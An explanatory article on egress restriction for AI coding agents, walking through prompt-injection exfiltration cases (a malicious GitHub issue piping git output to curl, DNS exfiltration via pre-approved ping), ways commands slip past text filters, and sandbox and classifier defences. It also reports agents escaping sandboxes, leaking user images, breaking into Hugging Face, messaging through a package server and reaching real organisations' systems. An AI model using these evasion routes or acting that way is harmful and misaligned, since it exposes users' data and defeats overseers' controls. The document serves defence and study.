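# Controlling where AI agents can send data: egress restriction for commands that agents write themselves

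## How an agent's command sends data out

Egress restriction limits a computer's outgoing network traffic, including which machines it may contact and what it may send them. Administrators have long applied it to servers and office networks, and developers now apply it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop through tools such as a command line, a web fetcher or a browser. The result of each action goes back to the model, which then produces the next one. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot write their own commands. The ability that lets such an agent download a software package also lets it upload a file, and an attacker can exploit that ability through a malicious instruction in something the agent reads. Security engineers call the result exfiltration, the movement of data to a party who should not have it.

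An agent with free-form shell execution can run any command line it writes, so the text it generates determines which addresses it contacts, whereas an ordinary program contacts addresses that its developers wrote into it or its user typed. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a proposal for restricting coding agents, ranks shell execution as their broadest power. A single unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install packages with the user's privileges.

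### From text to wire

A language model produces only text. The surrounding program, called the harness, treats text in an agreed format, typically a tool's name followed by its input, as an action. When the action is a command, the harness extracts it from the model's output and passes it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Until then, the command is only text, and the harness can refuse it.

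The shell splits the command into parts, fills in variables and starts the programs that the command names, often feeding the output of one into the next. Those programs usually run with the permissions of whoever started the agent. They can open that person's files and read environment variables, where developers commonly keep access keys. The command may show little of what the programs will do. For example, a command that runs a project's tests doesn't list the servers that the tests will contact.

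When one of the programs needs to reach a web server by name, such as example.com, it looks up the server's numeric address by sending a query to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Unless a server along the way already has the answer, the query reaches a name server that answers for the domain. The query itself can carry data out, because whoever runs that name server sees the full name requested, including any made-up prefix, even if the program makes no further connection.

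Once the program has the server's numeric address, it opens a connection and, for most sites, encrypts it with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. Someone watching the network can still see the numeric address, the volume of traffic, and usually the server's name. Encryption hides the rest from eavesdroppers and also from a company monitoring its own agent.

The request travels inside the encrypted connection. It has a method (GET asks for a page, POST submits something), a URL with a path and sometimes query parameters, headers (which usually carry any credentials), and sometimes a body holding a form or a file. The sender can put text of its choosing in the URL, headers and body. Even a GET request can send data out, because the server receives the full URL and can log it whether or not any page exists there. The server's response, which may redirect the program to another address,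 comes back through the shell to the model, and the loop continues.

### The Codex example

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the network settings of Codex's cloud version, gives a small example of this path. A user asks Codex to fix an issue, which is a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue looks ordinary. It contains a script, a report that running the script causes an error, and a request to run it and provide the output.

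The script is one line long. It uses Git, which records a project's history, to print the latest commit, or recorded change. The shell passes that output to curl, a program for making web requests, which sends it to an outside server in the body of a request. When Codex fetches the issue and runs the line, the attacker receives the commit. OpenAI describes the leaked data as the last commit message, but by default the git command also prints the lines of code that changed, so the attacker would also receive part of a private project's source code.

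Git, the shell, curl and the receiving server all work as intended, so there is no bug to patch, and the protection has to come from the settings around the agent. Codex's cloud version gives setup scripts full internet access but by default blocks access once the agent starts work, so the request in the example fails. A user who turns access on can limit it to listed domains and to the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The limit on methods would stop this POST, but an attacker who expected it could ask the agent to put the same text in the URL of a GET request.

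The points at which someone could have stopped the commit from leaving follow the path of the request:

| Point on the path | In the Codex example | Control that can act there |
|---|---|---|
| The model has written a command | One line that feeds git's output to curl | A check on the command, by software or a person, before it runs |
| A program tries to use the network | curl starts | No network access at all |
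| Name lookup and connection | The outside server's domain | A proxy that permits only listed domains |
| Credentials in the headers | None, since the server accepts anonymous posts | Placeholders, which something outside the sandbox exchanges for real keys |
| The exact URL | An address taken from the issue | Rules on which URLs the agent may fetch |
| The body | The commit | Inspection of the outgoing bytes |
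| The shell as a whole | Any command at all | Structured actions: named operations with typed fields, which trusted code checks and carries out |

Controls near the top of the table examine the text the agent wrote and must predict its effect. For example, the version of Codex that runs on a developer's machine asks for approval before it runs a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Controls further down act on actual traffic, with little evidence of why the agent sent it. The list of permitted domains also leaves a gap, because a permitted site may accept uploads to any account, including the attacker's.

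### What the agent gets to choose

An agent that writes its own commands chooses which program sends the data, where the data goes, how it is encoded and how many requests it is split across. If a rule blocks only curl, the agent can still send data with a Python script, `git push` or a browser. A filter that searches for a secret key won't match the same key in another encoding.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the number of requests varies. They asked an agent running on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, to summarise a web page. The page's title, description, body or link text included an instruction to make a web request containing a secret from the agent's context. At least one request reached the researchers' collection server in 423 of 480 runs, and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary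 gave the user no sign of the attack.

In half of the 480 runs, the instruction was to cut the secret into four fragments and send each one separately. This made the attack less reliable, with traffic arriving in about 77% of those runs, compared with 99% when the agent sent the secret whole. It also made the traffic harder to recognise, because a four-character fragment looks like any other parameter. The share of runs in which the first request exposed sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. The exact size of that drop is doubtful, because the paper reports an even lower figure for the first three requests combined, which is impossible under its own definition of the measure. The researchers also chose conditions that favoured the attacker, placing the secret directly in the model's context, so the success rates are weak evidence about current commercial agents.

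Agents can arrive at elaborate encodings without an attacker's help. According to research by the startup Parse, published by the *New York Times* and summarised in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026), OpenAI's agents created nearly a million shortened web links in July 2026. The links held encoded pieces of information that could work as a computer program when combined, and the programs were meant to get the agents past tests that keep bots off websites. The agents were trying to evade a barrier rather than leak a secret, but a filter designed around the size and shape of a typical leak is likely to encounter traffic that looks nothing like one.

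### Prompt injection, the lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

The Codex example is a case of prompt injection, in which the model follows an attacker's instruction that reached it as data or inside a prompt the user pasted. If the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system later processes, security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

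David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection.

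Training and warnings make leaks less likely. When Lan and colleagues added a rule to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) against obeying web content, the share of runs that leaked fell from 100% to 67%. Marking the web content as untrusted had no effect. Stronger models resist far better. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one public benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5 or 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt and try a hundred times. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble attempts to manipulate a person. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email that posed as a routine follow-up on a company restructuring and worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. In addition to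 training the model, OpenAI now checks whether an outgoing link would carry information from the conversation.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. Any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click provides the third. A coding agent with a shell and an open network has all three. It can hardly do its work without reading the project, and much of what it reads comes from strangers, so outside communication is the easiest of the three to remove. Willison lists more than a dozen products that were vulnerable in this way, including ChatGPT and Slack, and reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data left.

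An agent can also send data out without using a shell. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes an attack that the firm PromptArmor demonstrated in 2025 against Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. A poisoned integration guide on the web led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by having a second agent open a malicious site in a browser.

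*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains how a well-behaved program can do an attacker's work. Its example is a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it saved usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both the system and the user, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user could then give the compiler only files that the user was entitled to write.

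An agent that reads a stranger's bug report is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler, but Lan and colleagues point out a difference. The compiler could not determine whose authority it was using, whereas the agent cannot reliably determine what its user meant, because a request to fetch a page and an order inside that page arrive as the same kind of text. Hardy could repair the compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what the deputy can do, using safeguards that do not rely on a language model.

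### Where leaks begin

Anthropic divides the security risks of agents by whether they start with an outside attacker, the user, or the model itself, and any of these risks can lead to the same outgoing request.

Injected content can reach a coding agent through a project's README file, instruction files that the agent loads automatically, reusable prompt files known as skills, comments in source code, and the output of earlier commands (*Authority Is Not a String*). In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how often planted code leaked a secret in 20 real software projects. In each project's configuration or test files, they planted a script that would send the secret to a mock server, then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary jobs to do. Over 1,920 runs, the secret got out in 45.5% of the jobs that asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% of those that asked it to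 install and build the project, and 8.6% of bug fixes. The attacker hardly has to persuade the model in this set-up, because the planted code can run as part of the tests that the user asked for. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but no clear fall in leaks, often because the warning came after the script had run.

A malicious prompt can also arrive through the user. In February 2026, in a controlled internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee asking for help with a task and attached a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to read the file that holds the user's keys for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and post them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys 24 times. This result covers only one prompt, so it is not a general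 rate. Defences that look for departures from what the user wants can miss this kind of attack because the user supplies the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could protect the keys in such a case, through network controls that block the post whatever the intent behind it and file boundaries that keep the keys out of reach.

Other leaks involve no malicious instruction. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit the files and network that an agent's code can reach. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, which the agents posted to image-hosting sites under unlisted links (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens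 of third party incidents*). The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on anonymised user data, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The leaks predate the safeguards that OpenAI added after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*).

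Data can also leak without an attacker, during routine work. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 22 test tasks in which an honest user asks for a reasonable email, upload or document, but the material the agent attaches contains plain-text passwords or keys. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's firewall lists both "surprising behavior" by the agent and malicious instructions as ways for code to leak. Willison's trifecta covers only leaks that involve an attacker. When there is no attacker, private data and a way to send it out are enough for a leak, and a filter that screens incoming text for attacks has nothing to detect.

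### Credentials and everything else

Two kinds of data are at risk, and they need different protection. A credential, such as a password or an access key, lets a thief act as its owner on another service until the owner cancels it. The agent seldom needs to see the credential itself, because its requests can succeed with a dummy value if something outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key. Anthropic's argument for this arrangement is that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be leaked from it by a user, an attacker or the model.

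Placeholders cannot replace source code, customer records or private images, because the agent has to read the real data to do its job. The owner also cannot cancel such data after a leak. OpenAI had to ask the hosting companies to delete the 53 images, and some were still online when it disclosed the leak. Protecting this kind of data requires limits on where requests can go and what they can carry. Placeholders would have made no difference in the Codex example, because the outside server required no credential and the attacker wanted the commit itself.

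## Checking commands before they run

A check between the harness and the shell examines a command's text and can stop a leak before any program opens a file or a connection. The simplest check is a list of programs that may run without approval. Pattern rules compare the whole command line with a template, such as `git push` followed by any text. A language model used as a classifier can judge whether a command is acceptable by comparing it with what the user asked for, and a person can do the same from an approval prompt.

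### Rules that match text

Claude Code uses all four kinds of check. Users can write rules that allow commands, deny them or require a prompt, and Anthropic's documentation says that deny rules take precedence. For example, a rule that allows `npm test` followed by any text lets the agent run a project's tests without asking. Some read-only commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, are on a built-in list and need no rule.

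One line can hold several commands, so Claude Code splits each line at the shell's separators and requires permission for every part. It also strips certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, which run whatever command follows them. It doesn't strip others, including `docker exec`, so a rule that allows anything after `docker exec` lets any program run inside the container. If Claude Code can't parse a line, it asks the user.

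If an allow rule doesn't match a harmless variant of a command, the user sees an extra prompt. Gaps in deny rules are more serious because they may let a harmful variant run. For example, a rule against `git push` doesn't match the same push when an option comes before "push". Anthropic warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", and lecture slides from UT Austin describe such patterns as "guardrails against accidents".

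### Why the text does not fix the destination

cc-safe-setup's *Bash Domain Allowlist for Claude Code* offers a short filter that users can install as an extra layer of protection. The filter searches each command for "curl" and for "wget", a similar program, and lets the command run if it finds neither. Otherwise it extracts every address that begins with "http://" or "https://" and refuses the command if any domain is missing from a list. If it finds no such address, the command runs.

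This filter would stop the Codex example, in which the line names curl and spells out the attacker's address. Other ways of writing the same request get through:

| How the agent sends the request | What the filter finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| curl, with an unlisted address written out | The domain | Refused |
| curl, with the address in a variable set earlier | curl, but no address | Runs |
| curl, with the address read from a file by a nested command | curl, but no address | Runs |
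| A script, written earlier, that calls curl | The script's name | Runs |
| A Python program that makes its own request | Neither program name | Runs |
| `git push`, a package installer or `ping` | Neither program name | Runs |

The shell replaces a variable with its value, and a nested command with its output, after the filter has finished, so the filter doesn't see the resulting address. A stricter filter could refuse every curl command whose address it can't read, but it would also refuse many legitimate commands.

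If the program's name and the address are inside a script, neither appears in the command that runs it. The agent can write the script in one step, which looks like ordinary coding, and run it later by name. The script may also have come with the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command for clearing out old build files and recompiling a program. The instructions for what to delete are in a project file called a Makefile. With one Makefile the command deletes only the build files, and with another it deletes the source code and the project's history. A checker that receives only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

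Interpreters such as Python and Node run whatever program the agent gives them and can open connections without curl, a gap mentioned on the filter's page. Refusing all Python commands would close it, but would also stop much of the work that people use coding agents for. Many users have instead written rules that allow commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which in practice allow almost as much.

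Rules about files have the same weakness. In a May 2026 version of its documentation, Anthropic warned that a rule against reading a file covered Claude's file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opened the file.

Ordinary programs are the hardest to deal with because sending data is part of their normal work. `git push` uploads a project to the server set in the project's configuration, and a package installer contacts outside servers and may run code it downloads. For web requests, Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and `wget` and giving the agent a separate fetching tool with a list of permitted domains. Where the restriction must hold, it advises adding the sandbox's network controls, which don't depend on how the command is worded.

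### The pre-approved commands that leaked data

In 2025 a security researcher found that Claude Code ran `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig` without asking the user. These programs test connections or look up domain names. They look safe to approve in advance because they don't change any files, but each can trigger a DNS query for a name that the agent chooses.

*Claude Code: Data Exfiltration with DNS*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how the researcher found the flaw. The researcher noticed that the harmless command `whoami` ran without a permission prompt, searched Claude Code's program files for that word, and found the list of approved commands. The researcher then asked Claude which entries an attacker could abuse, and Claude identified the four commands.

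In the demonstration, a source-code file contained an instruction for the agent. Claude Code read the file, extracted an access key from the project's secrets file, put the key in front of a domain the researcher controlled, and pinged the resulting name. The DNS query delivered the key to the researcher's server, and the user never saw an approval prompt. Claude had refused more direct versions of the instruction and versions that used domains associated with security testing. It complied when the researcher disguised the reference to the secrets file and used a different domain.

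The researcher reported the flaw on May 26, 2025, and Anthropic reported it fixed on June 6. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-55284, with a severity of 7.1 out of 10. The advisory attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands", as reproduced in *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Version 1.0.4 contains the fix, and Anthropic has forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update.

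The researcher had proposed removing the four commands from the list, so that a person would have to approve them. That deals with those four, but whoever maintains such a list must still consider everything a program's arguments can make it do, including side effects such as a name lookup. DNS controls at the network boundary would have blocked the query whichever program made it.

### Normalising the command first

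A later flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.93 (CVE-2025-66032) let an attacker disguise a command so that the agent's check accepted it as read-only. The disguise used abbreviated options and a shell variable that stands for the space between words. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to convert each command into a standard form before checking it.

The checker, also called CARE, receives one command and the information needed to identify the files it refers to, such as the location of the project folder. It doesn't receive the user's request, the conversation or the agent's reasoning. Without running anything, it removes outer layers that pass a command to a second shell, resolves quotation marks and variables defined in the line, and decodes text in base64, a common encoding. In one example, these steps reveal that a command split across three variables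 would delete the system's log files.

CARE then parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. These cover the type of program, the sensitivity of the files involved, any match with 139 known attack patterns, and risky structure, such as feeding a download straight into an interpreter. It combines them as follows:

score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

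CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and refuses those that score 0.35 or more. A language model judges the commands in between, unless a rule has already found strong evidence of danger.

The program score for curl starts at 0.40, so a curl command with no other warning signs scores 0.12 and runs. A program that CARE doesn't recognise starts at 0.35 and also runs. Neither score depends on who owns the destination. In another of the paper's examples, a command that copies a folder to a different machine scores 0.345, and the language model approves it. The approval is correct, but the command could look much the same if the machine belonged to an attacker.

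Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands that they had not used to tune it. The 220 dangerous commands came mostly from Atomic Red Team, a library of simulated attacks, and RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code. Most of the 329 safe ones came from a collection of everyday shell commands. CARE detected 75.91% of the dangerous commands and wrongly refused three of the safe ones (0.91%). It took 2.32 milliseconds on average. A language model that judged every command without CARE's rules detected 67.27% of the dangerous commands and wrongly refused 11.25% of the safe ones.

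The low false-alarm rate depends on the threshold. With the language model switched off, lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection to 96.82%, but CARE then refused 23.10% of the safe commands. The test also covers destructive commands, changes to permissions and other kinds of harm, so the 75.91% detection rate is not specific to leaks.

CARE detected 90.8% of 250 commands disguised with known obfuscation methods. It did much worse on 600 commands that a language model had written in response to requests for attacks. Without any checker, 74.83% of these commands ran successfully in a test container. CARE reduced that to 52.50%, while its rules alone reduced it to 37.33%. The judging model had approved commands that the rules had flagged, perhaps because the same model had written the attacks.

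Liu and colleagues present CARE as a way to reduce risk alongside a sandbox. Because CARE checks each command separately, it can't detect an attack that downloads a file, makes it executable and runs it in three steps, or a leak spread over many requests. From its error rates, they calculate that if 1% of an agent's 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless commands.

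### Running the command in a trial copy

Wu and colleagues tested several checkers on harm that the command's text doesn't reveal. In 102 tasks, a user asked the agent to run a project tool that also deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time with no approval step, 69.6% with CARE, and 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to approve actions.

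The researchers' own system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's container, then runs the command with the network disabled. It records changed files, attempted connections and any credentials the command read, and gives a language model a short report. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. In a separate test, it stopped a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies but read the secrets file and tried to connect to outside servers.

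The comparison is limited because Wu and colleagues built the 102 tasks themselves, the harm in those tasks was damage to local files, and they ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's. The gaps were also smaller on SABER, an existing benchmark whose harms include leaked credentials. Harm occurred in 19.7% of its 682 tasks without approval, 15.0% with CARE, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

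Caper also has to keep the network off during the trial, because it can't undo a sent request the way it can restore a deleted file. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it, for example by writing a script that detects the trial and delays its harmful step.

### People and classifiers as approvers

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew, a problem it calls approval fatigue. By August, the approval rate was 97%.

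Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would.

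Auto mode refused 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default on several of Claude Code's paid plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action, and leaving out the results keeps injected text away from the classifier. A separate detector scans the results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

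Because this classifier has the record of tool calls, it can check more than a filter that reads one line. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can examine the script's contents, which were part of an earlier call. If the script came with the project, the classifier may have only its name.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check flags anything doubtful, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged actions. Together they block about 0.4% of benign actions, based on 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. They miss about 17% of overeager actions, meaning ones that go beyond what the user authorised, but that figure is based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a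 proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

A test more relevant to leaks used 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised. The classifier missed 5.7%. The quick check alone would have missed 1.8%, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier with attacks that included data theft. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, and the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

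The model behind the agent can also refuse an injected instruction before it writes any command. The success rates given earlier for attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. These rates rise with repeated attempts, so a model that resists most single attempts is less protected against an attacker who can keep trying.

A July 2026 evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured how often injection attacks succeeded with and without automatic checks. It used 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the checks. An automatic reviewer made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, reducing the success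 rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the results don't show how well the newer models would resist attacks designed for them.

### When the user supplies the attack

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out cloud keys in 24 of 25 runs. The employee saw nothing unusual. The email looked like a normal request between colleagues, and the instruction to send the keys was one of several setup steps.

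A classifier that checks whether the user wanted the action would find nothing unusual either, because the request is in the user's own message. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

Staff posted the prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might follow it. Staff then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

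Anthropic has since changed auto mode so that its classifier should never approve data exfiltration, even at the user's request. A user who wants to make such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An attacker therefore gains less by making it look as if the user consented, but the classifier still has to recognise an encoded upload among the setup steps as exfiltration.

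### What these checks catch that network rules miss

Much of the damage an agent can do involves no suspicious network traffic. A network rule can't stop a command from deleting unsaved work or an agent from misusing a service it is supposed to reach. Anthropic has recorded incidents in which agents deleted branches of a shared project after misreading an instruction and tried to change the structure of a live database. In another case, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about two thousand groups of containers, along with training jobs on hundreds of processors.

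Anthropic also compared Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, a model graded them, and people may choose different modes for different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap.

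These checks can also block an attempted leak. In one case, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode reduces the number of dangerous requests that network controls have to stop, but it misses some, and Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox.

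## Running agents with no network access

In a sandbox without a network connection, a command can't send data to a remote server, however it is written. An upload from a Python script or a `git push` fails just as curl does in the Codex example, even if the model has followed the malicious issue's instructions exactly. The agent can't download anything either, so someone has to work out in advance what it will need.

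### Preparing the work in advance

Internet access is off by default in Codex's cloud version. With this setting, only the setup scripts can go online, and they typically install the project's dependencies before the agent starts. Users who want a less strict setting can let the agent contact a preset list of common package sites supplied by OpenAI.

Access to secrets can also be limited to the setup phase. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex's cloud environments, ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, but secrets are available only to the setup scripts, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. A setup script can therefore use a key to download a company's private package, and the agent gets the package without the key. This protection fails if the script saves the key in a configuration file, because the file is still there when the agent starts.

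The setup phase has its own risk because many packages run code while they install, when the network is open and the secrets are present. An attacker who controls one of those packages doesn't need to persuade the agent to do anything. The planted scripts in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could also run in a setup phase that built the project. Owners can reduce the risk by fixing the exact version of every package and giving the setup script a key that can only download. They also need to review any change the agent makes to the project's dependency list, because the next setup phase may install from that list with the network on.

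An agent often discovers halfway through a task that it needs a package that wasn't installed during setup. It can install one without contacting the internet from a package mirror, a server on the private network that holds copies of public packages. The mirror has to be read-only from inside the sandbox, and its packages have to be downloaded in advance. If it fetches missing packages on request, it sends a name that the agent chose to the internet.

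In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited such a service during a cybersecurity evaluation. The service, Artifactory, supplied software packages inside the company. The agents wrote files to it to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They also reached the internet through it, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The incident ended with the break-in at Hugging Face.

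An agent without network access can read cached web pages, just as it can install packages from a mirror. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI now has its most advanced models browse and search a stored copy of the web during training. If the search engine and the pages are both inside the boundary, search queries and made-up URLs don't reach outsiders. A cached page can still contain a malicious instruction, but the agent has nowhere to send the data.

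The remaining connection is to the model, which usually runs on other machines. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it can pass commands in and collect their output, so the sandbox needs no network access. If the harness runs inside, it needs one connection, to the model's application programming interface (API). A small relay outside the sandbox can forward requests to the API, block all other traffic and add the API key, so code in the sandbox never has the key.

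### What an offline agent can and can't do

Working offline suits tasks whose materials the user can collect beforehand. Without a connection, an agent can fix a bug, restructure a program, write tests or analyse a folder of documents. If the tests normally call a database or a payment service, they need a local substitute, which has to be provided in the setup phase. The agent can upgrade a package if the mirror holds the new version, but it may also need newer documentation than the cached copy.

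An agent with no network access can't do tasks meant to affect or observe something outside its sandbox, such as deploying a website, sending an email, looking up today's prices or reproducing a fault that appears only on a live service. Some safety tests also need network access, because evaluators may want to know what a model would do with a real connection.

Data can also leave in the agent's finished work. An agent following a malicious instruction could copy a secret into the source code it returns, or add code that sends data out later, when someone runs the program on a connected machine. Shutting off the network doesn't prevent this, but it gives a person the chance to check the work before the data gets out. OpenAI advises Codex users to always review the agent's output and work log.

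### How the isolation works

On Linux, the usual tool is the network namespace, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, routing table and firewall rules. A new namespace has only a loopback interface, which lets programs inside it connect to one another but not to anything outside. An agent can still run a web server and its tests there. Any program the agent starts inherits the namespace, so the restriction applies to Python and Git as well as curl.

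Programs can also communicate through socket files, which a network namespace doesn't block. If the operator shares a folder that contains one, a process in the sandbox may be able to send commands to a program outside. The socket that controls Docker, a common system for running containers, is especially dangerous because a process with access to it can start a new container with a network connection.

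Containers on the same machine normally share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and can use only the virtual hardware that the host provides. The host can leave out the network card, or attach the virtual machine to a private network with no route to the internet. Even an agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine then has no network path to the internet unless it first breaks out.

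OpenAI combines these methods for research on its frontier models. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud boundaries cut the whole cluster off from the internet. SecurityWeek reported that the company redesigned its network in August 2026 so that taking over one workload isn't enough for an attacker or agent to reach the internet or internal networks.

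### Testing from the inside

A configuration file records what an administrator intended, and the network may behave differently. The direct way to find out is to run a short, trusted program inside the sandbox just before the agent starts, with the same permissions the agent will have. The program tries to get out by each likely path:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Result if isolation holds | What another result would mean |
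|---|---|---|
| Look up a new, random name under a domain the tester owns | The domain's name server receives nothing | A DNS server is forwarding queries |
| Connect to the tester's own server by numeric address, over both IPv4 and IPv6 | The server receives nothing | There is a route to the internet |
| Ask the package mirror for an outside address | The mirror refuses | The mirror can relay traffic |
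| Write a file to the mirror | The mirror refuses | Sandboxes can exchange messages |
| Contact the address where a cloud provider gives credentials to virtual machines | No answer | The agent could obtain cloud credentials |
| Send a request to the model's API | A normal answer | The permitted channel is broken |

The tester has to look for the first two results at the receiving end, because a DNS lookup can return an error inside the sandbox even though the query has already reached the outside server. Running the same program on a connected machine helps rule out the possibility that every attempt fails because the test itself is faulty.

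Fixed tests find only the openings that someone thought to check for. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic therefore asks organisations that run cybersecurity evaluations to have the model look for others. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The exercise takes place under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length before an evaluation begins, because evaluators may run the evaluation thousands of times, enough to make a rare escape likely.

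### The evaluations that were online by mistake

Anthropic adopted these rules after discovering that a misconfiguration had left some of its own evaluations connected to the internet. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, and it gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic eventually counted four incidents, involving seven runs and four models, all in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular.

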